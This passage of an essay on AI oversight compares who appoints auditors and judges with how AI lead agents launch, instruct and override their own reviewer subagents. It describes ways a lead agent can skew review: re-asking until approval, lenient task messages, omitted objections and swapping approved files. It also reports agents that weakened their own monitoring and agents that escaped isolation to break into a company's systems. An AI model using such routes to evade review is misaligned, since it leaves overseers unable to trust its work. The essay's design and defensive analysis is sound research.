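| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee for the autumn assessment; Anthropic supplied model use | Anthropic, in practice | METR, subject to required redactions |
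| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves staff | No fee; OpenAI covers costs | Ends after six weeks; a renewal needs OpenAI | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on internal-only models |

Neither METR nor Transluce took a fee for this work, so neither faced the most obvious pressure on Gujarat's auditors. But an evaluator that exists to study the most advanced models needs access to them, which only the companies can grant. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Since the six weeks end in January, Transluce may be finishing its first report while it negotiates the next round, the kind of timing that led Hamilton to object to renewable terms for judges.

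The companies do not seem to have looked for lenient evaluators. Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI's restrictions, calls its four choices of evaluator good, and METR's November review shows that an evaluator chosen by a company can disagree with it in public. A company that dropped METR after a critical report would also attract bad publicity. That risk does restrain companies, but it depends on outsiders noticing, and they would notice a cancelled agreement far more easily than one that quietly became narrower.

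### The audits Illinois will require

So far, AI companies have invited evaluators voluntarily or under pledges. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law requiring independent audits; California and New York have no such requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, the largest developers must undergo an audit every year under the Illinois law.

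Under Illinois's AI safety law, the developer chooses the auditor. It must "retain an independent third party" with proven technical expertise, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft, a technology supplier, says in its summary of the act that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. That presumably means shares or similar stakes, because the developer will normally pay for the audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, with copies sent to the state.

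The audit's scope is fairly narrow. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. A developer writes its own framework, within the law's requirements, and then hires an auditor to check whether it has followed that framework.

This arrangement handles appointment and pay as Gujarat's ordinary system did, with similar qualification requirements and conflict-of-interest rules as safeguards. Publishing the reports is an improvement, because in Gujarat they went to a regulator that mostly checked them only as a formality. The small number of clients is a disadvantage. An audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 factories a year, so it might lose about 7 percent of its work if one left, while an auditor with three AI developers as clients would lose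 a third.

Illinois could copy parts of the experiment by collecting a fee from developers, paying auditors from a common pool, and assigning them by lot, though there are few qualified auditors and some would have conflicts of interest. Re-checking the auditors' work would be harder. Two teams that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at a factor of about two, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. If a second evaluator arrived at 1.4, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether either had been lenient.

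## An AI agent that launches its own reviewer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, uses tools such as a file editor or a web browser, looks at the results and chooses its next step. On bigger jobs, a lead agent often splits the task into parts and launches subagents to do them. Some of these subagents may be reviewer agents, which judge another agent's work or proposed action. They often review the lead agent's own work.

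The lead agent writes each subagent's instructions, chooses what information to pass on, and decides what to do with the answers. Subagents can work in parallel, and each reads only its own part of the material. But this arrangement also gives the lead agent more control over its reviewers than a factory in Gujarat had over its auditor. The factory could hire a different firm the following year, while a lead agent can launch another reviewer within seconds.

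### How Claude Code launches a reviewer

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming and other work on a computer. The user talks to a main session, where Claude acts as the lead agent and can delegate work to subagents. Some subagents come with the product, and users can define others in a short file that holds a name, a description of when to use the subagent, and its standing instructions. The file can also restrict the subagent's tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude uses the descriptions to decide when to delegate. Claude can also choose a subagent's model, and its choice normally overrides the one in the file.

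An ordinary subagent starts without the conversation so far. It gets its standing instructions, usually the project's general instructions as well, and a task message that Claude writes. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*, the parent agent passes it nothing else, so the message has to include any file names or earlier decisions the subagent needs. When the subagent finishes, Claude receives its final report and may summarise it for the user.

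Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that "fresh is not the same as independent". A fresh reviewer reads the same project instructions as the session it is checking and by default runs on the same model. It also depends on the lead agent's account of the task. It may answer differently if asked to confirm that a repair works than if asked to find a case where the repair fails.

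Claude can also launch a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation along with the parent's instructions, tools and model. A fork is a good way to continue a line of reasoning elsewhere, but Soldani considers it the wrong way to check that reasoning because it has already read all the arguments for the work it is supposed to judge. Claude can start forks on its own by default, so a user who asks for a check may get one from a fork. Users can prevent this by typing @ and a reviewer's name, which guarantees that this reviewer runs, although Claude still writes the reviewer's task message.

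### When the session overrides the reviewer's permissions

Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine what an agent may do without asking. In plan mode, an agent can read files but not edit them, while in "acceptEdits" mode it can edit them without asking. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier approves or blocks its actions. A reviewer's definition can specify its own mode, but if the main session is in acceptEdits, auto, or "bypassPermissions", the most permissive mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and runs the reviewer in the session's mode.

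Suppose a user defines a reviewer in plan mode so that it can only read. If the main session is in acceptEdits mode, that mode overrides the reviewer's, and a reviewer with editing tools can change the files it is checking without anyone reviewing the change. Soldani points out that interactive sessions start in auto mode unless someone changes the settings, so the reviewer's mode is usually overridden. He advises limiting the reviewer's tools instead. A reviewer whose only tools read and search files cannot write in any mode, though its list should also leave out the tool for launching subagents, because a subagent might have more tools than the reviewer.

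The user or their organisation, not the lead agent, chooses the session's mode. A message from one agent cannot change another's permission settings or count as the user's approval. Claude controls a reviewer mostly by choosing it, instructing it and handling its report.

### The constitutional levers in software

| What the lead agent does | Constitutional lever | How it works in Claude Code | What limits it |
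|---|---|---|---|
| Launches a reviewer | Appointment | Claude chooses whether to launch one, which kind and on which model | Users can name a reviewer or block certain kinds |
| Writes the instructions | Terms of office | Claude writes the task message | The definition file adds standing instructions |
| Supplies the context | Jurisdiction | Claude chooses which files and facts to mention | A reviewer with reading tools can look further |
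| Stops or replaces the reviewer | Removal | Claude can stop a reviewer, redirect it or launch another | At most 20 normally run at once, with no limit on the total |
| Passes on the report | Publication of rulings | Claude may summarise the report | The full transcript stays on disk, for 30 days by default |

The terms of a reviewer's appointment are easy to vary in software. Anthropic's developer guide includes sample code that creates a security reviewer as either "strict" or "balanced" and gives the strict one a more capable model. The developer's program makes the choice in that example, but a lead agent can do much the same through the task message.

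The context a reviewer is given resembles a court's jurisdiction, because a reviewer can only object to what it can see. Hungary's parliament removed tax and budget laws from the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction, and a lead agent can narrow a review by asking about one file out of ten. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), distinguishes judges that only read the material supplied to them from judges that run code, open files or look up sources before deciding. A lead agent has much less power to limit what the second kind sees. The survey also notes that role names, extra calls and voting do not by themselves amount to a checking process, so labelling a subagent "reviewer" is weak evidence that it checks the work.

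Instead of replacing a reviewer that rejects its work, Claude can take a milder option that governments rarely have with judges. It can resume the finished reviewer, which keeps its full history, explain why the objection is mistaken, and ask it to reconsider. The reviewer treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal directions. Sometimes the objection is mistaken, but a reviewer that follows its launcher's directions is in a weak position to insist on any objection.

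A lead agent can leave a reviewer's objection out of its summary, much as Beata Szydło refused to publish the Polish Constitutional Tribunal's rulings (last row of the table). A user can find the omission in the transcript if they think to look.

### Asking again

Suppose a reviewer approves a faulty piece of work with probability 0.2. If the lead agent launches *n* reviewers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 36 percent with two reviewers, 67 percent with five and 89 percent with ten.

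The danger comes from counting only the approvals. Five reviewers can be an excellent check if someone other than the agent decides how to combine their verdicts. The table assumes that each reviewer also approves sound work with probability 0.9.

| Rule for five reviews | Faulty work passes | Sound work passes |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 67% | Almost always |
| At least three must approve | 6% | 99% |
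| All five must approve | 0.03% | 59% |

A lead agent that keeps asking until a reviewer approves its work is using the rule in the first row, even if the user sees only one review. If half of all work is faulty, 18 percent of the work that passes a single review is faulty. When the lead agent may try up to five times, the share rises to 40 percent, though the approvals look identical to the user.

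Reviewers running on the same model will often make the same mistake on the same material, so asking again raises the chance of a wrong approval by less than the formula suggests. If they give identical verdicts in half of all cases and independent ones in the rest, five attempts produce at least one wrong approval 44 percent of the time. But the lead agent can also change the instructions, the model or the context between attempts. If a more lenient task message raises each reviewer's chance of wrongly approving from 0.2 to 0.4, two independent attempts give a 64 percent chance of a wrong approval.

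A lead agent can have good reasons to launch another reviewer. After a rejection, it is supposed to repair the work and have it checked again, and a reviewer may also have crashed or misread the task. The arithmetic applies when the work has not changed, even if the agent has no bad intent, because an agent that reruns only the reviews it finds implausible will mostly rerun rejections.

### Whether a separate reviewer helps

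*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of separate review with self-checking. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and runs its commands. The researchers tested 17 ways of checking work with seven coding models, on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. In some designs, the agent checked its own work when it tried to finish. In others, a separate critic that could not edit the work started fresh, ran its own tests and sent its findings back for repair.

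Averaged over the seven models, the separate critic raised the share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench, depending on the design. Self-checking at the end changed the share by 0.7 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 to 6.2 points on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, the best self-checking design was therefore almost as good as the best critic, but it raised costs by about 50 percent compared with having no check, while the critics raised them by at most 4 percent.

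In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the job finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent fixed the pattern and passed. A critic can catch such errors because an agent testing its own work tends to try the cases it already had in mind.

Zhang and colleagues also varied what the critic saw. Some critics received only the task and the agent's changes, while others also received the full record of how the agent had worked. The full record helped on Terminal-Bench but hurt on a third set of visual tasks. So seeing the author's reasoning does not always spoil a review, although these critics started as separate agents rather than as forks.

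The effect of controlling context is clearer in *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a team of agents that search for answers to hard questions. The agents post findings to a shared board, and the lead agent keeps the subagents independent by deciding for each search whether the subagent may read the board. When the researchers let every subagent read it, teams stuck with a wrong first candidate in 32.2 percent of runs instead of 22.3 percent, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

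In both studies the harness launched the dedicated reviewers, and the agents whose work they checked had no say in it. The studies therefore show that separate review is worth having, but not how much of its value would remain if the agent under review chose the reviewer.

### Whom lead agents trust

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested how lead agents hand out authority. They built 1,890 tasks and ran them on 16 systems that combined eight lead models with three harnesses. In each task the lead agent had four subagents, one of which had a risky goal, such as ignoring a danger or following an attacker's instructions. The lead agent could not change any files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorised.

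Each subagent had a label stating, for example, its model or whether it belonged to the lead agent's model family, and the researchers could make the label false. In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with a cleaning tool that in fact deleted every cache directory. The lead agent gave the job to an outside model falsely labeled as a member of the lead agent's family, while the real family member only inspected the tool's code. Another subagent verified the result after the deletion, and the task ended as a success.

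When at least one subagent contradicted the risky advice, lead agents still adopted it or let the risky subagent carry out the work in 72.0 percent of cases on average, with a range of 48 to 100 percent across the systems. Consulting more subagents helped only partly. When lead agents consulted all four, a safer answer was available in 84.0 percent of the tasks where one subagent recommended something dangerous, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0 percent.

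Labels seem to have had a large effect. Lead agents obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9 percent of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6 percent when they were reversed. These figures call for some caution. In the examples Mao and colleagues describe, the mix of models behind the labels also changed. An AI model scored the runs, though its scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96.

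In mixed teams, the subagent from the lead agent's own model family received about 20 percentage points more than an even share of the tasks. This looks like a president appointing people from the same party. But lead agents responded more to corrections from other families, which is the opposite of what we would expect from simple favouritism. They still preferred the risky answer in 3.3 percent of tasks after a correction from another family, compared with 24.0 percent after a correction from their own.

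Timing also mattered. With all four subagents consulted, the risk still spread in 13.4 percent of tasks if the lead agent changed course before the first action, and in 56.5 percent if it changed course afterwards. In Claude Code, reviewers run in the background by default and report in a later turn, so a lead agent that keeps working in the meantime may receive a good review too late.

### Models that judge their own work

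A Claude Code reviewer runs on the lead agent's model unless someone chooses another, so it matters whether models favour their own work, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to early studies, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right every time.

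Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight current models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models showed this bias. In longer simulated conversations with patients, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias in the single-question test.

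The gap might be due to shared opinions. It cannot be due to the quality of the answer, because every judge saw the same text. A model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it and then approve of answers that recommend it. A reviewer running on the same model as the author can therefore miss the author's mistakes even if it has no loyalty to the author. This resembles Epstein and Posner's finding that presidents gain more from like-minded justices than from grateful ones.

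Detailed marking criteria do not remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges that used such criteria still favoured their own outputs, especially those they recognised as their own. The evidence that models favour related models is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that judge text and images together. Among four models built on the Qwen family, nine of the twelve scores for how one model treated another were favourable. Twelve coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7 percent of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

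These results come from ranking and scoring answers, which depends heavily on taste. A code reviewer that runs a failing test has less room for favouritism. Zhang and colleagues' critic, a Qwen model, did not consistently help the two Qwen agents less than the others. Averaged over the four critic designs, the Qwen agents gained more than the others on Terminal-Bench, about 15 and 10 points, but only about 1 and 4 points on SWE-bench, where another company's model gained 17.

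### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to test whether a lead agent picks its reviewer for leniency. Zhang and colleagues assigned the critic themselves, Ansari and colleagues had every model judge every answer, and in Mao and colleagues' tasks the lead agents chose whom to trust with a user's job. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is a related but different problem.

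Researchers could adapt the Gujarat experiment to test whether lead agents shop for approval. They could offer lead agents several reviewers with known records, some strict and some lenient, let half the lead agents choose freely, and assign reviewers to the others at random. They could then compare how often faulty work passed in each group. They could also count how often a lead agent launches a second reviewer after a rejection without changing the work. Until someone collects such data, the claim that lead agents shop for approval is plausible but has no direct evidence.

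### Where the parallel fails

Madison counted on ambition to make officeholders defend their offices. A reviewer agent has no career or salary, and usually no office that outlasts the task. No one has shown that it values anything it would lose if the lead agent stopped it. Dismissing one reviewer also does not make the next more compliant, since a new subagent has no information about the dismissal.

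A reviewer agent that cannot fear dismissal has one less reason to be lenient, but it also has no personal reason to resist the lead agent. Its strictness comes from its training and its instructions, some of which the lead agent writes. Protection from dismissal would therefore do little to make it stricter. Lisa Cook's protection matters because she wants to keep her seat on the Federal Reserve's board and because her vote counts there. Only the second reason can apply to a reviewer agent, so keeping it running is useful only if the lead agent cannot ignore its objections.

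Another difference is that a lead agent can fill twenty seats with copies of one model, and nobody has to confirm them. Twenty copies with the same instructions are closer to a single judge with twenty votes. A government that packs a court has to find real people, and some of them turn out to think independently, as Earl Warren and William Brennan did.

A lead agent can spoil a review without wanting control over the reviewer, whereas the governments that captured courts in Venezuela and Hungary wanted control over them, or at least acted as if they did. In *DynaFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent on examples in which another model wrote short programs that launched and instructed subagents. They started with 2,257 examples, all of which had led to the correct answer. Only 712 remained after an AI judge screened them for three faults: review instructions that steered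 the reviewer towards an expected answer or restricted its freedom to check, unsupported claims presented as facts, and information lost between agents.

The 1,545 rejected examples are an upper limit on the number with biased reviews, because some were rejected for the other two faults. But biased reviews were common enough for the researchers to screen for them, even though the lead agent had nothing obvious to gain from a lenient review. A model that already believes the answer is 42 may naturally ask a reviewer to confirm it, as people do with their colleagues. Looking for a motive would miss such cases, but a lead agent's instructions, unlike a president's private reasons for choosing a judge, are written down, and anyone with access to the transcript can read them.

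## Designs that take the choice of reviewer away from the AI agent under review

A lead agent that launches, instructs and replaces its own reviewers has a kind of control that accountants have long tried to prevent. Their rule, called separation of duties, is that no party may complete a sensitive action alone. For example, the employee who orders goods should not also approve the invoice and release the payment, so a false order is paid only if a second person helps or is careless. David Clark and David Wilson gave the rule a central place in computer security in 1987, and it is now control AC-5 in the security catalogue of NIST, the American standards agency.

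The rule works only if the second party is independent of the first. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, quotes the security company Kovrr's warning that people cannot approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". If two agents review each other's requests, and each approves the other's to get its own through, the second approval adds little.

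### Adding a holder or splitting the authority

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell real separation from just adding more agents. Their example is a bank that may owe a client compensation. In system A, the agent handling the case has no access to payments, so the client gets nothing. In system B, the agent can pay the client directly. In system C, the agent can only request a payment, and a separate reviewer has to approve it.

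For each outcome, Chen and colleagues look for the smallest groups of participants that can bring it about. No group can pay the client in system A, the handler can pay alone in system B, and the handler and reviewer must act together in system C. If system B had a second handler with full payment access, the bank would have more agents, but either handler could still pay alone. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. They use the term authority separation for arrangements like system C, where neither agent can pay without the other.

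They applied this to 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. When Codex has to ask the user for approval, its main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user. The average number of participants needed is (318 + 2 × 279) / 597, or about 1.47. In Full Access mode the agent can bring about all 599 alone, so the average is 1. The mode adds only two outcomes, and its main effect is to let the agent bring about 279 others without the user.

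Agents that Codex launches have the same authority as the agent that launched them, so launching more of them only copies that authority. OpenCode's planning mode bars its main agent from editing files with the usual tool, but the agent can still change them through the command line, so it can reach every outcome it could reach alone before. Gemini's optional AI reviewer does separate authority, and in the default mode it raises the average number of participants from 1.86 to 2.84.

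These figures measure the number of participants, not how well they judge. A reviewer that approves everything counts the same as a strict one, and an AI reviewer counts the same as a human. The method can therefore identify missing checks but not show whether existing ones work.

### Counting the agents that could have stopped the harm

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) calls an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way there, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided the harm whatever the others did. A decision process has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible on every path to harm.

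If the harm is a wrongful payment by the bank, the definition gives these results:

| Arrangement | Who could have made sure of stopping the payment | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One handler can pay alone | The handler | 1 |
| Two handlers act in turn, and either can pay alone | Nobody, if the first one pays | 0 |
| The handler requests and one reviewer must approve | Both | 2 |
| The handler may try another reviewer after a refusal | Only the handler, if the first reviewer approves | 1 |

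Adding a second handler makes things worse. If the first handler pays wrongly, it could not have guaranteed safety by refusing to pay, because the second might then have paid. The second handler never got a turn. A reviewer adds oversight only if its refusal is final. In the last arrangement, the handler could have replaced the first reviewer and asked someone else, so that reviewer's refusal would not have protected the bank.

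Mohsen and Naumov's example has six factories around three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant into one of two lakes, and four loads in the same lake kill its fish. If a single agent decides for all six factories, only that agent could have prevented any deaths. If one agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three, either can save the fish by putting one load in each lake, because the other can then add at most two loads to any one lake. Dividing the decisions among three agents also gives two-oversight, so adding the third agent does not strengthen the guarantee.

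Mohsen and Naumov prove in general that if any way of dividing the decisions gives *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. The proof gives every decision point a rank, with harm at rank zero. The rank can fall by at most one per step, and every decision point has an option that does not lower it. If the process starts at rank *k* or higher, the designer gives agent 1 all the points of rank 1, agent 2 those of rank 2, and so on up to *k*. Every path to harm must descend through each of these ranks, and at each one the agent in charge could have chosen an option that did not lower the rank. They also give an efficient procedure that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

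The theorem assumes that agents decide in turn and can see what has happened so far. If they all decide at once, there may be no responsible agent. More seriously, the definition concerns what an agent could do. Mohsen and Naumov say that two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, but the other agent must still recognise the danger and act. Two copies of a model with the same blind spot can satisfy the definition and still both let the harm happen. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each verdict before the reviewers see one another's.

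### Four designs

Jing built the simplest of the four designs. A planner drafts an action, a gate allows or blocks it, an executor carries it out if allowed, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is ordinary software that applies 17 written rules, so arguments can't change the result. The agent can't edit the gate, the rules or the log.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the researchers built at Amazon for running agents. A human issues the first grant, a record of the files, websites and other resources an agent may use. The agent can launch child agents and issue grants to them, but the system refuses any grant wider than the parent's, and no agent can grant anything to itself. The researchers proved these limits with a proof checker; they argue that the whole system is safe but haven't proved it. The limits stop an agent from gaining power through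 a more privileged helper, but still allow replication, because a child can hold nearly everything its parent holds.

L3M also takes the decision to request a review away from the agent. The software determines whether a tool call needs review based on the tool's possible effects. By default, a call needs review if the system cannot undo those effects and the human has not limited their reach in advance. A reviewer model without any tools reads the call and the agent's reason for it, then judges the call safe or risky. If the reviewer judges the call risky, the agent can withdraw it, find another way to do the work, or defend the call, by default for one more round. If they still disagree, a human decides. If no human is present, the call fails by default.

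L3M reserves some approvals for humans. An agent may edit the script that builds a program, but only a human can approve the script for use. The approval covers only that exact text, so any later edit cancels it.

The weak point is the reviewer's evidence, because the agent writes the reason that the reviewer reads. Eisenach and colleagues admit that this reason may leave out where a value came from or what private data a request carries. By default, the reviewer may also run on the same model as the agent. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an extra defence and rely mainly on the grants.

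*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) deals with evidence more directly. It proposes AAM/5C, a model for the computer systems of large organisations. One layer proposes an action, another decides whether the rules permit it, a third issues the authorisation, and a separate component verifies the authorisation before the action runs. Two human signatures seal the rules, and components other than the agent under review must confirm the facts on which the decision depends. Otherwise, an agent allowed to cut prices by up to 5 percent could misreport the current price to make a 20 percent cut look like 4 percent.

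The fourth design covers agents with many different owners. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), the agents vote on the operational rules for each task, and the system stores those rules as programs on a public blockchain. Humans set the rules of evaluation, such as how quickly an agent's reputation changes, and a human panel decides disputes. But the agents still have some control over evaluation because they set the quality threshold for each task, and if they set it low, most of them will look competent.

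AgentCity also depends on four "clerk" agents, which register participants, run the debates, present the evidence and turn decisions into code. The human-written rules limit what clerks may do, but Ruan and Zhang assume clerks are trustworthy and leave the possibility of a corrupt one for later work. Hamilton complained that New York's governor could get his way with the state's appointment council by choosing when it met, which suggests that this omission is significant.

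| Design | Who starts the check | Who writes its rules | Who can remove the checker | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing's gate | Software, before each action | The operator, in a file the agent can't edit | The operator | The proposed action itself |
| L3M | Software, according to the tool's possible effects | The human sets how much needs review | The human, who can switch review off | The agent, through its call and stated reason |
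| AAM/5C | The architecture, for every action | Humans, with two signatures | Not the agent under judgment | Components other than that agent |
| AgentCity | Monitoring software or human adjudicators | Humans for evaluation, agents for tasks | A two-thirds majority of the human panel | Execution logs and clerk agents |

### Measured effects

Only Jing's study measures in detail what separation achieves and costs. Its 313 test cases include ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands and disguised ones, for example a forbidden file path in an unusual spelling. These are the results for 117 disguised attacks:

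| Protection | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Text rules applied to each command | 43.6% |
| Full gate with approvals and a log | 30.8% |
| Full gate plus a sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox is an operating system feature that restricts where a program can write. It stopped three quarters of the attacks that the full gate had let through by limiting where everyone could write, without dividing any decision between two parties. As Jing points out, separation of duties should therefore get credit for, at most, the fall to 30.8 percent.

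The 7.7 percent comes partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran a set of the attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 took effect, or 7.6 percent. The model had also predicted five, but none of them were the same attacks, so the similar rates are weaker evidence that the model is accurate. In one of the attacks that took effect, the agent deleted a file on another disk volume, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion.

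Instructions alone did much worse. Jing told three AI models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous and gave each 59 disguised attacks. They let through 53, 56 and 59, but these counts include attacks for which the model requested approval, because Jing assumed the same agent would then grant it. The models would have done better with an attentive human answering the requests. The scoring does show that a request for approval gives little protection when the agent that makes it also answers it.

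The tests also exposed a flaw in the approvals. At first an approval covered only the description of an action, so an agent could get a file approved, change its contents and run it. This trick deleted a decoy file in two of seven trials, but in none once approvals covered the file's exact contents. Jing also had to make approvals single-use, because an agent could otherwise reuse an old one.

In return, the system wrongly refused six of 54 ordinary tasks, or 11 percent, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 22 percent. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did. When eight processes wrote to the log at once, it lost 31 percent of the entries, which would have left the auditor with an incomplete record. Jing fixed this with a lock that made each write about 4.5 times slower.

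All of this comes from one researcher's tests on one Windows computer, and Jing did not test collusion between agents. The other designs have less evidence. L3M is a working system, and Eisenach and colleagues have begun to evaluate it on Terminal-Bench. AAM/5C is an untested proposal, and Goujon labels its figures, such as fixing incidents in under a minute, as targets. Ruan and Zhang have designed an experiment for AgentCity but have no results yet.

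### Who appoints the last appointer

All four designs take the choice of reviewer away from the agent and give it to a human, which raises the question of who chose that human. L3M enforces the grant a person issues, even if it is careless. A company that picks the reviewers for its own agents has no reason to favour a particular agent, but it may still prefer lenient reviews, as the factories in Gujarat did. The same problem arises when outside evaluators review the AI companies themselves.

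A design can make the last appointer harder to capture, though it cannot remove this regress. AgentCity divides the final say among at least five human adjudicators, and preferably seven. Adjudicators may not judge cases involving their own agents, or be the sole approver of the same type of decision more than twice in a row. A two-thirds majority can remove an adjudicator who misbehaves. On a panel of seven that takes five votes, so a faction of five could use this power to remove the other two, much as a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament could end the terms of the other side's judges. Ruan and Zhang accept that their design has no defence if both the panel and most of the agents turn bad.

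The regress is less of a problem inside one organisation, where someone already answers for the whole system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, point out that an organisation no longer has this control over the whole system once its agents deal with other organisations' agents. The open internet has no central authority, so there may be nobody whose choice of a first appointer everyone would accept.

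### Tired humans and stale reviewers

Human approval is a useful check only if the person giving it pays attention. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents, and Jing notes that humans are persuadable. According to the AuthorityLens figures, Gemini's default mode requires the user's confirmation for 473 of the 552 outcomes it can bring about, and someone who has to confirm so much will probably stop reading the requests.

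L3M's remedy is to call on the human only when the agent and its reviewer cannot agree. If agents propose 1,000 reviewable actions a day and 2 percent end in disagreement, the human has 20 to consider, few enough to read properly. But the human never sees the actions that the reviewer wrongly approved. To catch some of these, someone would have to check a random sample of approved actions, as the engineering colleges did with a fifth of the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

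Jing's system treats silence as refusal, as does L3M when it runs unattended. This protects against a human who has stopped paying attention altogether, but not against one who clicks yes every time.

A reviewer that nobody can replace may fall behind the models it reviews, and agents or attackers may learn its blind spots. Törnberg would make a reviewer's authority depend on its past performance, with recorded reasons and independent appeals. Törnberg admits that performance measures can reward conformity and concentrate power among established reviewers, and that appeals can repeat the original bias.

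Since a reviewer agent has no career to protect, a designer can replace it often, as long as the agent under review chooses neither the timing nor the replacement. Replacing reviewers on a fixed schedule, or after they fail a test with planted faults, would meet this condition, but replacing one just after it has rejected something would not.

### The cost of a second party

Splitting authority lets more parties block or delay action, either by refusing sound requests or by being unavailable, as the American labour board was when it lacked a quorum. The time a second party adds depends on who or what it is. Jing's gate took 4 to 6 milliseconds when its log was empty. Finding the oldest entry in a log of 50,000 lines took two thirds of a second, which Jing later cut to less than a quarter of a second. A human approver may take minutes or hours. Jing's gate also costs nothing in model fees,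 whereas asking an AI model to judge an action cost 22 cents on average.

It therefore makes sense to require a second party only where a mistake is hard to reverse. L3M lets agents act without review when the system can undo the effect, and a bank could similarly require a reviewer only for payments above a certain sum. The bank would then have to watch for agents that split one large payment into several small ones.

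### Testing the rules themselves

Törnberg argues that researchers should test such rules by experiment before relying on them. This is easier with AI agents than with courts, because researchers can give groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, change a single rule, and compare the results. Törnberg wants them to measure what a group achieves separately from whether it stays within the goals humans set for it, because a rule could improve a group's performance while making it more likely to depart from those goals.

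Ruan and Zhang plan to run groups of 200 agents ten times under each of four levels of governance, from no rules to the full AgentCity design. Törnberg has also set up MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents that publishes its rules in machine-readable form and logs every decision. It could serve as a testbed, though Törnberg both designed and runs it and has no results to report yet.

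Such tests have to record what the agents do as well as what the rules permit. Törnberg describes a July 2026 case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during cybersecurity tests. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began to divide up the work. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked. If two agents with separate duties found a similar channel, they could agree on their approvals in advance while appearing to follow every formal rule.
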